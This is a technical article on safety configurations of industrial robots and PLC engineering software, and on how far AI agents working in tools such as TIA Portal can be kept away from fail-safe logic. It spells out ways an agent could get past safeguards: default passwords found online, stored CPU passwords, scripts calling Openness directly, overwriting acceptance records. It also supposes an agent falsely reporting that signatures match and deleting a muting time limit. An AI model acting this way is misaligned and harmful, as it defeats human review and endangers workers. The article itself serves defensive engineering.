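Robot controllers also use passwords and checksums to keep robot programs separate from safety settings, but the safety side consists mostly of settings rather than code. The manufacturer writes functions such as "stop if the tool moves too fast", outside organizations certify them, and the people who build the robot cell enter the values. A code generator for robot programs therefore normally has no safety code to write, but it can still write a program that injures someone without exceeding any limit.

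### Motion programs and safety configurations

A motion program tells the robot where to move, how fast, and when to open or close the gripper. Each manufacturer has its own language. These lines all move the tool in a straight line to a pallet at up to one meter per second:

```
ABB RAPID:   MoveL pPallet, v1000, z50, tGripper;

KUKA KRL:    $VEL.CP = 1.0
             LIN XPALLET

URScript:    movel(pallet, a=1.2, v=1.0)
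```

The speed is an ordinary value, and anyone who can edit the program can change it. The limits are in a separate safety configuration. In ABB's current robots, a safety controller inside the robot controller enforces them, using a set of functions called SafeMove. According to ABB's *Functional safety and SafeMove* (2025), it can supervise the following, depending on the robot and the options the customer buys:

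| Setting | Possible use in the robot cell |
|---|---|
| Speed of the tool, the elbow and each axis | Keep the stopping distance short |
| Safe zones for the tool and upper arm | Keep the robot away from the fence |
| Orientation of the tool | Keep a nozzle from pointing at the operator |
| Force at the tool (some robots) | Limit how hard the robot can press |
| Standstill | Let someone load a part while the motors are on |
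| Stop behavior | Choose which signal stops the robot, and how |

The safety controller compares the position that the main computer commanded for each motor with the position the motor reached. A difference greater than the permitted lag points to a fault in the drive system. The safety controller also compares the robot's position and speed with the limits in the safety configuration. If the robot crosses a limit, the safety controller stops it or switches an output signal, depending on the settings.

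A mistake in the motion program passes the first comparison, because the robot goes exactly where the program sends it. The second comparison can catch the mistake only if it takes the robot across a limit. A wrong gate in a Siemens safety program similarly passes the comparison of the two calculations, because both follow the program as written.

Robots and safety PLCs differ in what people lock. Rockwell Automation's *Safety Lock/Unlock dialog box* lists safety programs, routines and tags among the things the lock protects, all of which someone has to write. With SafeMove, people mostly protect settings for zones, tools and speeds. A reviewer has less logic to read, but still has to catch wrong values, such as 3.2 meters entered instead of 2.3.

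SafeMove still involves a little logic, because engineers can combine signals before and after the supervision functions. For example, a violation signal is 1 when there is no violation, and ABB warns that engineers must combine it with a signal showing that the safety controller is operational. Otherwise, another device could act on an invalid value. Such expressions are short, but a language model could get them wrong in the same ways as PLC code.

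### Who can change the settings

Suppose a factory moves its fence outward and an engineer wants to enlarge the robot's zone by 20 centimeters. In ABB's system, anyone may create or view a safety configuration, but only a user with the "Safety Services" right may load it into the controller. After loading it, the engineer restarts the controller and tests the new border at two or more points on each side, preferably at the highest permitted speed. She then checks that the checksum on the robot's handheld control panel matches the one in the printed report, signs the report and marks the configuration as validated. Someone with a separate right then locks the configuration.

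The factory can skip the last step, locking the configuration. The robot still runs in automatic mode with an unlocked configuration and only displays a warning. ABB recommends, but does not require, that ordinary users, including the default user, have none of the safety rights. An AI agent using the default user's account is kept out of the safety settings only if an administrator has followed this advice.

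Several details matter for software that works on the project:

- Engineers can edit the configuration file only in RobotStudio, ABB's engineering software. If someone changes the file in a text editor, it becomes invalid and the robot cannot run with it. But RobotStudio is also where people write motion programs.
- A reset to factory settings leaves the safety configuration empty, with no safety functions active until someone loads a new one.
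- A configuration from a backup needs no new validation, because it is identical to the earlier one. If someone has rebuilt the cell since then, the old zones may be in the wrong place even though their checksum is on a signed report.

Engineers can also divide the configuration into protected groups, each with its own checksum. Changing one group leaves the other checksums as they were, and only the changed part needs validation.

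Universal Robots, which makes collaborative robots (robots designed to work close to people), has a shorter procedure. In its *Preparing the Robot Safety Settings*, the user opens the safety settings, unlocks them with a password given in the instructions, enters the new values, and confirms that the robot should apply them and restart. The company's *Secure setup of UR cobots* tells customers to change default passwords because anyone can find them with a web search. An AI agent with web access can find them the same way.

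The robot's screen shows a checksum of four characters. If each character can be any letter or digit, there are about 1.7 million possible values, which is enough to detect accidental changes. The post *Safety Checksum* on the company's forum explains that software cannot read this value directly. The configuration files contain a different, purely numerical checksum, and reading it does not count as a safety function.

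ABB's robots let the motion program read the safety checksum. In another forum post, *Safety Checksum To PLC*, a user suggests sending it to the PLC, which could compare it with the accepted value every few minutes and alert someone to a forgotten change. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but because the motion program supplies the checksum, a faulty or generated program could keep sending an old one as a constant. The same post lists a function that, judging by its name, returns the PIN code for the operating mode, so companies should check what else a motion program can read.

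### What a program can do inside the limits

Suppose a robot carries a knife for trimming plastic parts, and its safety configuration limits the tool to 250 millimeters per second and 150 newtons. A code generator writes a program that moves the knife at 200 millimeters per second past the place where an operator loads parts. If her hand is 30 centimeters away, the knife reaches it in 1.5 seconds without triggering the speed limit.

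The force limit does not help much either. If a flat gripper plate touches her hand over 10 square centimeters, 150 newtons produce a pressure of 15 newtons per square centimeter. The edge of the knife might touch her along two centimeters with a width of a tenth of a millimeter, or 0.02 square centimeters. The same force then produces 7,500 newtons per square centimeter, 500 times as much. (The figures are illustrative, but the ratio depends only on the two areas.)

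Universal Robots' *Risk Assessment* therefore requires additional safeguarding where the built-in safety functions cannot reduce the risk enough, for example when the tool is hazardous. A fence or light curtain around the knife protects the operator whatever the program does, whereas a lower speed limit only gives her more time to react.

The gripper is a similar case, because zones and speed limits apply to the robot but not to a box the gripper has released. Suppose the program opens the gripper while the robot is swinging toward the fence at two meters per second, with the box two meters above the floor. The box takes 0.35 seconds to fall to 1.4 meters and travels 70 centimeters in that time. If the fence is 1.4 meters high and less than 70 centimeters away, the box clears it even though the robot has stayed in its zone.

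Zones also need a margin because the robot starts braking only after it crosses the border. ABB gives a reaction time of at most 4 milliseconds. At 1.5 meters per second, the tool travels up to 6 millimeters before braking starts, then another 22.5 centimeters if it slows evenly over 0.3 seconds. It would therefore hit a fence 10 centimeters beyond the border. Engineers who test the border with a slow program may not discover this problem until a faster program replaces it.

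### Tools and loads

The safety controller depends on the motion program for some information, just as a safety program sometimes has to use values from a standard program. For example, the position of a knife's tip depends on which tool the robot is holding, and ABB stresses that the active tool in SafeMove has to match the one in the motion program. If a generated program uses the wrong tool definition, the safety controller may supervise the wrong point in space. When a robot changes tools, ABB requires a safe network signal to supervise the choice. When someone changes the tool's coordinate system, which a programmer might consider an ordinary edit, the person responsible for safety also has to decide whether the safety configuration needs updating.

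For the load, ABB has a better solution. When SafeMove limits the force, it has to know how heavy the part in the gripper is. The motion program selects the load with an instruction called `GripLoad`, and the safety controller then checks it:

1. The selected load has to match one of up to eight loads in the safety configuration.
2. The robot has to be inside a zone where changing loads is allowed.
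3. The robot moves straight up out of the zone at a set speed, with the tool at a set angle.
4. During this movement, the safety controller compares the measured torques in the joints with the torques it expects for each load.
5. If the selected load fits, it becomes the active one. If not, the robot stops and cannot move in automatic mode until someone repeats the check in manual mode.

This is a physical version of what Siemens calls a plausibility check. If generated code specifies an empty gripper while the robot is holding a 10-kilogram box, the joint torques will still reflect the box's weight. The check is weaker if the specified and actual loads weigh nearly the same or the movement puts little torque on the joints.

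### Programs written by language models

Zhou, Chen and colleagues at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden tested a system that writes RAPID programs and runs them in RobotStudio (*Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol*, 2026). The model receives excerpts from ABB's reference manual and from 106 working programs supplied by a vehicle manufacturer. It operates RobotStudio through 16 tools, including ones that load a program, start the simulation and read error messages. The functions the paper lists for these tools do not include changing the safety configuration.

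Without the excerpts, the model wrote five complete programs, but only one passed a check of its content. The others contained mistakes such as invented instructions. With the excerpts, all 21 programs had the correct structure. A further check of ten programs flagged four for correction because of problems including unsafe movements, excessive speed, missing tools and wrong data types.

The simulation exposed other mistakes. One program released boxes 40 millimeters above the top of a box that was 100 millimeters high. With boxes 200 millimeters high, the same setting put the release point 60 millimeters inside the box, and the suction gripper did not let go. The code was valid and the robot could reach every position, so the problem appeared only when the program ran.

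In a longer task, the robot had to stack 14 boxes in a pyramid. It succeeded on the first attempt with low boxes. With tall boxes, the first two attempts failed because the robot could not reach some positions, and the third stopped after six boxes because a wrist joint had turned too far. The system succeeded after changing how the robot returned to its starting position. No physical robot ran the code. A placement counted as successful if the box came off the gripper and stayed near its intended place on the pallet, so a program that carried each box across the operator's workplace could have passed this test.

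Fares and Herbold (2025), in *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation*, studied smaller changes to existing RAPID programs from a German machine builder. They used Llama 3.1 70B, an older model that a company can run on its own computer, and 1,720 simple routines for testing:

| Task | Correct results |
|---|---|
| Change a value, such as the speed | about 99% |
| Add a movement at a distance from an existing position | about 91%, with several attempts |
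| Reverse a route | about 77 to 83% |

A rule-based program judged the results by checking the code, so the figures do not measure whether a robot would have hit anything. Newer models would probably do better. But the first task, changing a speed, also shows that a harmless edit and a dangerous one can differ by a single number. It is the easiest thing to ask of the model, and if the request gave the wrong speed, a model that followed it exactly would still be marked correct.

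As evidence from physical robots, Fares and Herbold cite Instruct2Act, an earlier system that succeeded in 70% of tasks in simulation and 60% on a real robot. Instruct2Act writes Python for tabletop tasks, so these figures are only a rough guide to results for RAPID. Results for RAPID may not carry over to KRL or URScript either.

A code generator could be useful for writing tests of the safety configuration. ABB recommends using RAPID programs for these tests because they make testing quicker and repeatable. To test a limit of 500 millimeters per second, the program moves the tool slightly faster, and the safety controller should stop the robot. If the generator writes 450 by mistake, the robot does not stop, and the engineer notices the problem. She should still check the event log, because a robot that stops for another reason can make a bad test look successful. She also has to keep people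 out of the cell, since ABB's test procedures require her to switch off the other signal-controlled supervision functions first.

### How the safety PLC stops the robot

SafeMove does not detect people. In a typical cell, the guard door, light curtain and emergency stop connect to the safety PLC, which sends the robot a stop signal over a safe network. As with the other safety signals in the cell, 0 means stop.

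In the safety configuration, engineers choose which stop each signal triggers. An automatic stop works only in automatic mode, while an emergency stop works in every mode. If the guard door triggers the automatic stop, a technician can open the door, switch to manual mode and move the robot while pressing the enabling switch. The safety controller then limits the speed to 250 millimeters per second, and users can lower this limit but not raise it. The robot controller provides the speed monitoring that the safety PLC's mode logic depends on.

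They also determine how the robot stops. In a category 0 stop, the controller cuts the power to the motors immediately. In a category 1 stop, it brakes the robot under control, along the programmed path, and then cuts the power.

For the distance between the light curtain and the robot, designers have to add up the whole chain. The robot's reaction time below is from ABB, and the other values are illustrative:

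| Part of the chain | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain | 15 ms |
| Safety PLC and network | 50 ms |
| Reaction of the robot controller | 10 ms |
| Robot braking to a standstill | 400 ms |
| Total | 475 ms |

At 1.6 meters per second, a person covers 76 centimeters in that time, and the additional clearance C is added to this distance. Braking takes up most of the total and depends on the robot's speed and load, which the motion program controls. A speed limit in SafeMove prevents a generated program from moving the robot too fast for the position of the light curtain.

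ABB rates SafeMove, together with its safety module and the robot controller, at PL d. That is enough for the guard door if people enter only occasionally. If frequent jams raise the requirement to PL e, designers need another method, such as contactors that the safety PLC switches directly.

ABB bases its claim partly on the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1, the safety standard for industrial robots. Under the clause ABB cites, a single fault must not disable a safety function, and the robot must stay in a safe state until someone corrects the fault. ISO revised the standard in 2025, but ABB's June 2025 manual still lists the 2011 edition. A company that has to meet the 2025 edition, including its rules for safety parameters, therefore needs a manufacturer's declaration that names that edition.

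Signals also travel from the robot to the safety PLC. At a loading station, the robot can signal that it is outside the operator's zone, and the safety PLC then lets the operator reach in. Her safety depends on two devices with separate checksums. If someone moves the zone border by 30 centimeters, SafeMove's checksum changes but the signature of the PLC's safety program does not, so a reviewer who checks only the PLC would miss the change.

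## Can an AI agent be confined to standard logic in the engineering software?

A company can confine an AI agent to standard logic, but it has to enforce the limit through passwords, user accounts and the controller, not through the agent's instructions. In Siemens' TIA Portal, the interface that agents use can also export, import and compile fail-safe blocks. Comparing the safety signatures before and after the agent's work shows whether the safety program has changed.

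### What outside software can do in a safety project

TIA Portal Openness is the engineering interface of TIA Portal. Through it, another program can do much of what an engineer does with a mouse, such as creating a block or compiling a project. The code generator AutoPLC used it to compile its drafts. In the 2022 manual for version 18 of its safety software, Siemens lists what Openness supports in safety projects:

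| Function | Example in the robot cell |
|---|---|
| Export and import fail-safe blocks | Save the muting block as a file, change it and put it back |
| Compile the software, including the safety program | Produce a new, valid signature |
| Set, revoke and log in with the safety program's password | Open the safety program for editing |
| Change fail-safe settings of the CPU and modules | Let the two channels of the door switch disagree for longer |
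| Insert or remove fail-safe CPUs and modules | Delete the input module of the door switch |
| Declare or delete fail-safe variables | Connect "door closed" to a different input |
| Read signatures and print the safety summary | Prepare the documents for acceptance |
| Load the program into the controller | Not supported |

An agent could therefore raise the muting time from four seconds to six and compile the program, but could not use Openness to load it into the CPU. The robot cell keeps running the accepted safety program until someone loads the project.

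The change stays in the project, though. If an engineer adds an operator message a week later and loads everything, using the password for fail-safe blocks, she also loads the new muting time unless she notices that the signature has changed. The restriction also applies only to Openness, so an agent that can control the mouse and keyboard could click the ordinary download button.

Openness can check whether the safety program has a password and whether someone is logged in. Logging in and revoking the password both require the current password. If an engineer has typed it into a login script, an agent that can read the script can read the password too. The password functions work only in projects without project protection, the setting that lets an administrator manage users and their rights.

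Openness can also set the user name for the safety program's change history. A company could use this to record an agent's edits under a separate name, but a carelessly written script could record them under an engineer's name. The logged name is therefore weak evidence of who made a change.

Siemens warns in the manual that users must ensure safety data stays intact when any such outside tool handles it, because the safety software cannot detect a violation. For example, a version control tool might merge two versions of the muting block and lose the network with the time limit. If the result still compiles, it gets a valid signature. Comparing signatures would show that the program differs from the accepted version, but not whether the change was intended, which Siemens leaves to be checked at acceptance.

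Siemens also does not permit the use of Openness in productive operation, so an agent may not use this interface to keep adjusting a running plant. Siemens requires any external tool connected to safety data to meet the IEC 61508-3 requirements for offline support tools, which are tools people use during development.

### Changes in versions 20 and 21

Siemens' *Readme TIA Portal Openness* (2025), for version 20, still warns of restrictions in fail-safe projects and refers to the safety manual for details. According to Devicebase's *Sales and delivery release STEP 7 Safety Basic / Advanced V20*, a copy of Siemens' release notice, central user management now covers permissions for fail-safe functions. Siemens also stopped selling a separate Safety Basic license and now includes the basic safety functions for its smaller fail-safe controllers in the ordinary programming license.

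Version 21 gives outside software more access. Devicebase's *Sales and delivery release STEP 7 Safety Basic / Advanced V21* lists three additions to Openness:

- It can change settings of fail-safe input and output modules in bulk.
- It can read the project's safety signatures from the safety administration editor.
- It can switch the fail-safe capability of a PLC on or off.

Reading signatures makes automatic checks easier. The function that switches off the fail-safe capability is more drastic, because the CPU then works like a standard one. If someone loaded such a project into the robot cell's CPU, the fail-safe output modules would no longer receive valid PROFIsafe messages and should keep the contactors open. The robot would stand still, which is safe but halts production.

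Neither release notice lists loading to the controller as a new function, so the exclusion probably still applies. A company should confirm this in the safety manual for its own version, since one added function would remove the restriction.

### Agents that work in TIA Portal

Siemens sells its own agent, the Eigen Engineering Agent. Robotics & Automation News (2026) reported in April that ANDRITZ Metals, which builds metal-processing plants, had used it to generate code, write documentation and resolve problems in TIA Portal. According to Siemens' product page, *Eigen Engineering Agent*, the agent writes and adapts code in ladder and in SCL, Siemens' version of Structured Text. It can also change the properties of many PLC objects at once and configure hardware, networks and drives.

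Siemens Xcelerator Community's *Meet Eigen Engineering Agent* (2026) describes an agent that works on the real project, reading its function blocks, data types and drive configuration. Siemens says that all the agent's actions run directly in TIA Portal, and that it checks and corrects its own work so that engineers review the output instead of building from scratch. The product page doesn't mention safety programs, so a buyer can't tell from it whether the agent refuses to edit fail-safe blocks, reads them, or edits them once someone has logged in.

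Other developers connect general models, such as Claude or Gemini, to TIA Portal through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving language models access to tools. The Latvian company SIA A4 Studio publishes *TiaCommander*, which offers 230 actions. *T-IA Connect* is advertised as having more than 393 tools, plus simulation and automated tests. A smaller extension, *TIA-Portal MCP-Server*, connects GitHub Copilot to TIA Portal.

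| Tool | Relevant functions | Fail-safe blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Eigen Engineering Agent | Writes SCL and ladder, configures hardware | Not mentioned |
| *TiaCommander* | Writes SCL, ladder and function block diagrams, imports blocks, stores CPU passwords, loads the PLC | Not mentioned |
| *T-IA Connect* | Creates and changes blocks, tags and hardware, compiles, simulates | Not mentioned |
| *TIA-Portal MCP-Server* | Exports all blocks, compiles | Not mentioned |

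Despite these gaps, a tool with a general import function may be able to import fail-safe blocks, even if its developers never considered safety programs, because Openness supports exporting and importing such blocks. A4 Studio lists only standard models among the PLCs it tested in-house, which suggests that it has not tried the tool on a fail-safe CPU.

*TiaCommander* loads a program into a PLC only after the caller sends the sentence "I understand this will modify the PLC". The caller is the language model, which can read the required sentence in the tool's description, so this confirmation prevents some accidental calls but does not prove that a person agreed. Siemens' exclusion should also prevent downloads to a fail-safe CPU, although the manual does not specify whether this applies when only the standard program has changed.

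A company can find out what a tool does by trying it on a practice project that nobody will load into a machine:

1. An engineer creates a small safety program with a guard door block, sets a password and logs out.
2. She asks the agent to list, read and export the guard door block.
3. She asks it to replace an AND with an OR, import the block and compile the program.
4. She logs in to the safety program and repeats the requests.

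If step 3 succeeds, the password does not work as a barrier in that setup. If only step 4 succeeds, logging out before each agent session is essential. She should repeat the test after every update because these tools change quickly.

### Where each barrier works

A barrier's strength depends mainly on where it is enforced. An agent that can edit files on the engineer's computer might change a tool's settings there, but that does not change the password stored in the CPU.

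| Barrier | What enforces it | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Separate safety controller | The hardware | The same engineering software edits both programs |
| Controller password | The controller | Someone stores the password in the agent's tool or leaves a session open |
| Safety program password | The engineering software | An engineer stays logged in, or nobody has set a password |
| User rights | The engineering software, with a central user server if the company has one | The agent runs under an engineer's account |
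| License | The engineering software | The computer already has the license |
| Restricted tool list | The program that connects the model | The agent can also run its own scripts |
| Language restriction | The code generator | It learns ladder, or edits exported files |
| Written instruction | Nothing outside the model | The model misreads or ignores it |

A separate safety controller separates the safety program from the standard program only while they run. In PLCnext Engineer, users who log on to the safety-related area can add safety devices, change their settings and write the program `S_Main` in the same software they use to edit the conveyor logic. An agent with that login would have the same access. A separate controller confines an agent much better if engineers keep the controller's project on another computer.

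The controller password is the protection closest to the machine. Whatever an agent does to the project, it cannot replace the guard door logic in the CPU without the password for fail-safe blocks. *TiaCommander* encrypts stored CPU passwords and does not show them to the model, but the agent can still use them. A4 Studio describes password storage as a way to read live values from the PLC. An engineer should therefore store only a password that allows reading, if the CPU has one, and never the password for changing fail-safe blocks. A key switch, where the controller has one, adds a barrier that software cannot bypass.

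The safety program's password protects the project only while nobody is logged in. *TiaCommander* can attach to a running TIA Portal session. If an engineer has logged in to the safety program there, her login probably covers the agent's actions too. ManualsLib's *Configuring Fail-Safe Controllers*, an excerpt from a Siemens guideline, lists three ways to end this access: logging out in the safety administration, deleting the access rights through the Online menu, and closing TIA Portal. Closing TIA Portal is the easiest of these to check.

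The password may also be missing, because Siemens allows work without one during commissioning, when changes are most frequent and using an agent is most tempting. PLCnext Engineer instead prompts for a new password the first time someone edits safety data. Whoever makes that edit chooses the password, so an engineer should make it before an agent opens the project.

User rights are better suited to agents than a shared password, because the agent can have its own account that lacks permission to change fail-safe data. The logs then show which edits it made. Membership in the Windows group "Siemens TIA Openness", which *TIA-Portal MCP-Server* requires, only controls whether a user's programs may use Openness, not which blocks they may edit. Siemens also recommends running Openness applications with ordinary user rights instead of administrator rights. This limits the damage they can do to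 the computer, but an ordinary Windows user can still have every right in the safety project.

Licenses were never meant as protection, but a company could once have given an agent a computer without the safety license and expected the agent to have trouble editing the safety program. Since version 20, the ordinary license has included the basic safety functions for the smaller fail-safe controllers, so withholding the safety license no longer works for them. An engineer who updates the software may not notice that this restriction is gone.

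### Tool lists and instructions

Restricting the agent's tool list can work well if the agent has no other access to the engineering software. *T-IA Connect* can lock its write and delete functions, so the agent can only read the project and suggest changes.

The list has to restrict which blocks the agent can act on, as well as which actions it can take. An agent needs an import function to deliver new conveyor code, and the same function might accept a fail-safe block. Removing only the tools with "safety" in their names would leave that function available. The connecting program should check the type of each block and refuse fail-safe ones, including when the agent asks to delete, rename or overwrite them.

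An agent with terminal access can bypass even a good list. A4 Studio recommends combining *TiaCommander* with another tool that gives the model a terminal and file access across the whole computer. The agent could then write a short program that calls Openness directly, including the functions for fail-safe blocks. This could happen without any bad intent. An instruction file for a similar project, published on SkillsMP, recommends the prepared tools for single edits and Openness scripts for bulk changes. If someone asks the model to rename a variable in every block, the recommended method is a script, and those blocks may include the muting block.

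The same project, Ecosyste.ms' *totally-integrated-claude*, has a preview step in its writing tools. A preview is useful only if an engineer reads it and can see which blocks will change.

A written instruction such as "do not edit the safety program" is easy to add and will prevent many mistakes, since the model may not know which blocks to leave alone. However, it doesn't prevent the agent from editing the program. In the PLCWorld tests, GPT-5.5 sometimes broke constraints written in its task description. Instructions may also be ambiguous when they conflict, such as when an engineer asks the agent to fix all compile errors and one of them is in a fail-safe block.

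A company that wants stronger confinement can keep the agent out of the real project. An engineer exports the conveyor blocks and imports them into a second project with a standard CPU, together with a copy of the data block that carries values to and from the safety program. The agent can edit, compile and simulate there. The engineer then reviews the blocks and imports them into the real project herself. The agent loses some context, such as the reason for a safety stop, and the engineer has more work. But the second project contains no safety program for the agent to change, whatever tools it has.

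### Ladder code and the accidental barrier

Siemens restricted fail-safe blocks to ladder and function block diagrams, so code generators that produced only Structured Text could not write them. The restriction was not intended as protection against AI tools.

The Eigen agent's ladder generation weakens this barrier, as does *TiaCommander*, which can build ladder and function block diagrams with 69 types of instruction, including logic, timers and comparisons. A4 Studio does not list Siemens' ready-made safety instructions for emergency stops, guard doors or muting, so an agent might have trouble writing a complete safety program this way. But a small change can do enough harm, and turning `A AND B` into `A OR B` in ladder only takes moving one contact from the main line to a parallel branch.

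Ladder's graphical form was also a weaker barrier than it appeared, because Openness exports a block as an XML text file that lists the contacts and the connections between them. A language model can edit that text without being able to draw ladder diagrams. Siemens' *TIA Portal V20 Technical Slides* (2024) presents a new export and import format for ladder, intended for continuous integration, in which software automatically compiles and tests each change. A format that makes ladder code easier for such software to handle probably makes it easier for a language model too.

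No published experiment shows how often a model would edit a fail-safe block correctly, or how often TIA Portal would reject the edited block. A compiler would catch a broken connection but not a contact in the wrong branch, because that is still valid ladder logic.

### How other manufacturers compare

An agent that tries to change the guard door logic in a signed Rockwell GuardLogix program should get an error, because someone would have to delete the safety signature first. In a Siemens project with an open login, the same edit succeeds and changes the signature. Rockwell's protection depends on people generating the signature and setting the safety lock, so it is weakest during commissioning, when neither may be in place.

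Beckhoff, another maker of control systems, describes how to import and export safety logic as XML files in *Import und Export von XML-Dateien* (2024), a manual for its TwinCAT 3 safety editor. Other software can therefore prepare safety logic outside the editor. On a Beckhoff system, protection against safety logic written by an agent has to come when someone imports the file or loads the result into the controller.

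The safe data types in CODESYS do not restrict access. An agent with permission to edit a safety block can declare a variable as `SAFEBOOL` as easily as a person can.

Users of CODESYS, Schneider Electric and other systems should put the same questions to the manufacturer before they connect an agent:

- Can outside software create, change or import safety blocks?
- Can it log in to the safety program, and does it share an engineer's open login?
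- Can it load the safety program into the controller?
- Which of these answers could change with an update?

A manufacturer may answer "no" to the first question because the programming interface has no such function. The company should then ask about file import and about an agent that operates the screen as a person would.

### Comparing signatures before and after

Passwords and user rights can fail without anyone noticing, so engineers should check the result as well. Suppose the agent's task is to make the robot cell's conveyor start more smoothly. The safety program should stay exactly as it is. With Siemens software, the procedure could look like this:

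1. An engineer compiles the accepted project and checks that its collective signature matches the CPU and the acceptance record. She writes down all the safety signatures and archives a copy where the agent cannot change it.
2. She makes sure that the safety program has a password, logs out and closes TIA Portal.
3. The agent opens a working copy under its own account, which has no safety rights, and edits the conveyor code.
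4. After the agent's session has ended, the engineer opens the working copy, logs in and recompiles both programs.
5. She reads the signatures again and compares them with her list.
6. If a signature is different or missing, she stops. Nobody loads the project until someone has explained the difference.
7. If all the signatures match, she reviews the changes to the standard program and then loads it.

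The engineer has to recompile in step 4 because the software calculates the safety program's signature during compiling. If an edited block has not been compiled, she might be looking at the old signature. She should not ask the agent to compare the signatures, since it could wrongly report a match. A separate script can compare them through Openness, as long as the agent cannot edit the script or the list.

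This is how the check would respond to different edits:

| What the agent did | Signatures afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the conveyor's starting ramp | Same | Normal review |
| Raised the muting limit in the safety program | Software and collective signatures differ | Stop |
| Gave the door switch's module a new address | Hardware and collective signatures differ | Stop |
| Switched off the PLC's fail-safe capability | Probably missing | Stop |
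| Added `MutingRequest := TRUE;` to the conveyor code | Same | Missed |

Some signature differences will be false alarms. According to ManualsLib, the safety program needs recompiling when someone changes a standard data block that it reads or writes. If the agent adds a variable to such a block, a signature may change even though the safety logic looks the same. Updating ready-made fail-safe blocks to a newer version can also change the signature. The engineer should still stop, because she cannot tell from the signature alone whether the cause is harmless. She can compare the working copy with the archived project to see which blocks differ. To avoid needless stops, she can finalize the contents of the exchange interface before the agent begins.

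### What the comparison misses

The main weakness, shown in the last row of the table, is that standard code can cause problems without an edit to the safety program. These problems leave the signatures unchanged, so the engineer has to look for them in step 7. The standard functions that run directly before and after the safety program are especially easy to overlook.

The agent may also change settings outside the PLC code. Siemens' Eigen agent, for example, can set drive parameters. A lower torque limit could make a motor brake more slowly, so that the machine is still moving when a person reaches it, even though the safety program sends its stop signal on time and its signature is unchanged. A company should therefore add the drive settings that affect stopping time to the list of protected values, and compare them before and after the agent's work too.

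The procedure compares two moments and can miss what happened between them. If the agent somehow loaded a changed safety program into the CPU and then restored the project, the working copy would pass, so the engineer should also read the signature in the CPU again. The change history, if enabled, can show whether anyone loaded a program between the two checks.

An agent would be unlikely to find a changed program with the same signature by trial and error. A first full compile takes 30 to 60 seconds, according to A4 Studio. At 30 seconds each, compiling as many programs as a 32-bit signature has possible values would take about 4,000 years. A skilled attacker could probably construct a match directly, so where an attack is a realistic concern, the engineer should compare the complete safety programs instead of only their signatures.

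## What happens when software gains access to the safety program?

If an AI agent can only read the safety program, almost all of the protection remains. Once it can draft changes, safety depends on how well people review them. If it can also load its changes into the controller, the machine may run again before anyone has reviewed them. The controller's fault detection keeps working in each case, but it does not detect whether the program is correct.

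### Reading

An agent that reads the safety program can write better standard code. In the robot cell, it would see that `SafetyOK` stays FALSE until someone presses reset, and could write the conveyor logic to match. Reading the safety program doesn't change it, so its signature and acceptance remain valid.

Read access to the safety program still carries some risk. An agent that knows the plausibility checks can write standard code that satisfies them, for example by sending the two acknowledgment numbers in place of the operator. It can also explain the safety program wrongly. If it tells an engineer that the muting time limit only prevents traffic jams on the conveyor, she may delete the limit using her own password. If the language model runs on a provider's servers, a description of the exact conditions that stop the machine also leaves the factory.

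### Drafting

When an agent drafts changes, it edits a copy of the project, and an engineer reviews the result, loads it and has it accepted. The CPU password and the acceptance procedure stay in place, but the change no longer comes from someone who knows the machine. An engineer who raises the muting time herself will probably consider whether someone could walk in behind a pallet, but if an agent drafts that change, the reviewer may be the first person to consider it.

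The reviewer therefore has to catch more. If a share e of the drafts contain a mistake and reviewers catch a share c of those mistakes, the share of drafts that get through with a mistake is:

e × (1 − c)

In the CycleBench tests, about 13% of the short standard programs were wrong. If drafts of safety logic were equally unreliable and reviewers caught nine mistakes out of ten, about one draft in 78 would pass review with a mistake. To reduce this to one in 1,000, reviewers would have to catch more than 99% of the mistakes. These figures are only illustrative, because the error rate for fail-safe blocks is unknown and many mistakes would merely stop the machine.

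Drafting also becomes faster, but acceptance takes as long as before. A factory that used to change its muting logic once a year might now want to try five versions in a month, and the reviewer would have to find time to check them all.

### Changing and loading without a person

An agent that can load its own changes needs the password for fail-safe blocks, so the password no longer keeps the agent's mistakes out of the controller. The changes still alter the signature, but if the agent can also write to the acceptance record, it may enter the new signature there as routine cleanup. A later comparison will then show no difference.

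| Access | What the protection loses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Confidentiality of the safety logic | Passwords, signatures and acceptance |
| Drafting | An author who understands the change | CPU password, review and acceptance |
| Changing and loading | Passwords, review and acceptance before the restart | Fault detection, and a key switch if someone has turned it to run |

A company that allows an AI agent only to draft changes to the safety program can end up letting it load them too, without ever deciding to. If an engineer approves forty drafts in an afternoon without reading them, the agent is in effect changing the safety program on its own.

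### A muting limit disappears

Suppose that, instead of raising the four-second muting limit for the longer pallets herself, the engineer asks an agent to get rid of the unwanted stops. The accepted logic, without the reset, looks like this in Structured Text:

```
MuteTimer(IN := S_Sensor1 AND S_Sensor2, PT := T#4s);
S_Muting := S_Sensor1 AND S_Sensor2 AND NOT MuteTimer.Q;
S_RobotEnable := S_DoorClosed AND S_EStopOK
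                 AND (S_CurtainClear OR S_Muting);
```

A pallet in the gap covers both muting sensors. After four seconds `MuteTimer.Q` becomes TRUE and muting ends. The agent replaces the first two lines with one:

```
S_Muting := S_Sensor1 AND S_Sensor2;
```

The unwanted stops disappear, because muting now lasts as long as the pallet covers the sensors. But the muting timer is there to limit how long the light curtain can be out of action, not to estimate when the pallet has passed. The new line still looks like better programming, because it is shorter and because a sensor is often a better choice than a timer in standard code, as in the gripper example from Kim and colleagues.

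With the draft, a pallet that jams in the gap keeps both sensors covered, so the curtain stays muted. A worker who squeezes past to free the pallet walks up to a moving robot. With the accepted program, the robot would have stopped four seconds after the pallet covered the sensors. The draft also lets anyone switch off the curtain for a whole shift by taping over the two sensors.

### Why the faulty draft runs

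The compiler accepts the draft because all the variables exist and have the right types, and no rule of the language requires a time limit on muting. If the program used a ready-made muting block with a built-in limit, the agent could not delete the timer, but it might set the limit to several minutes if the block allowed it.

Fault detection does not help either. In the simplified form of Siemens' method, the CPU calculates `S_Muting` and then its opposite. With a jammed pallet, the two results would be:

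| Time since the pallet covered both sensors | Accepted program | Draft |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1 and 0, robot runs | 1 and 0, robot runs |
| 5 seconds | 0 and 1, robot stops | 1 and 0, robot runs |
| 10 minutes | 0 and 1, robot stays stopped | 1 and 0, robot runs |

The results are opposite in every row, so the CPU finds no fault and runs the draft exactly as the agent wrote it.

The new signature is valid too. It differs from the one in the acceptance record, but the engineer expects this because she asked for a change to the muting logic. She cannot tell from the signature whether the agent made that change or a more dangerous one.

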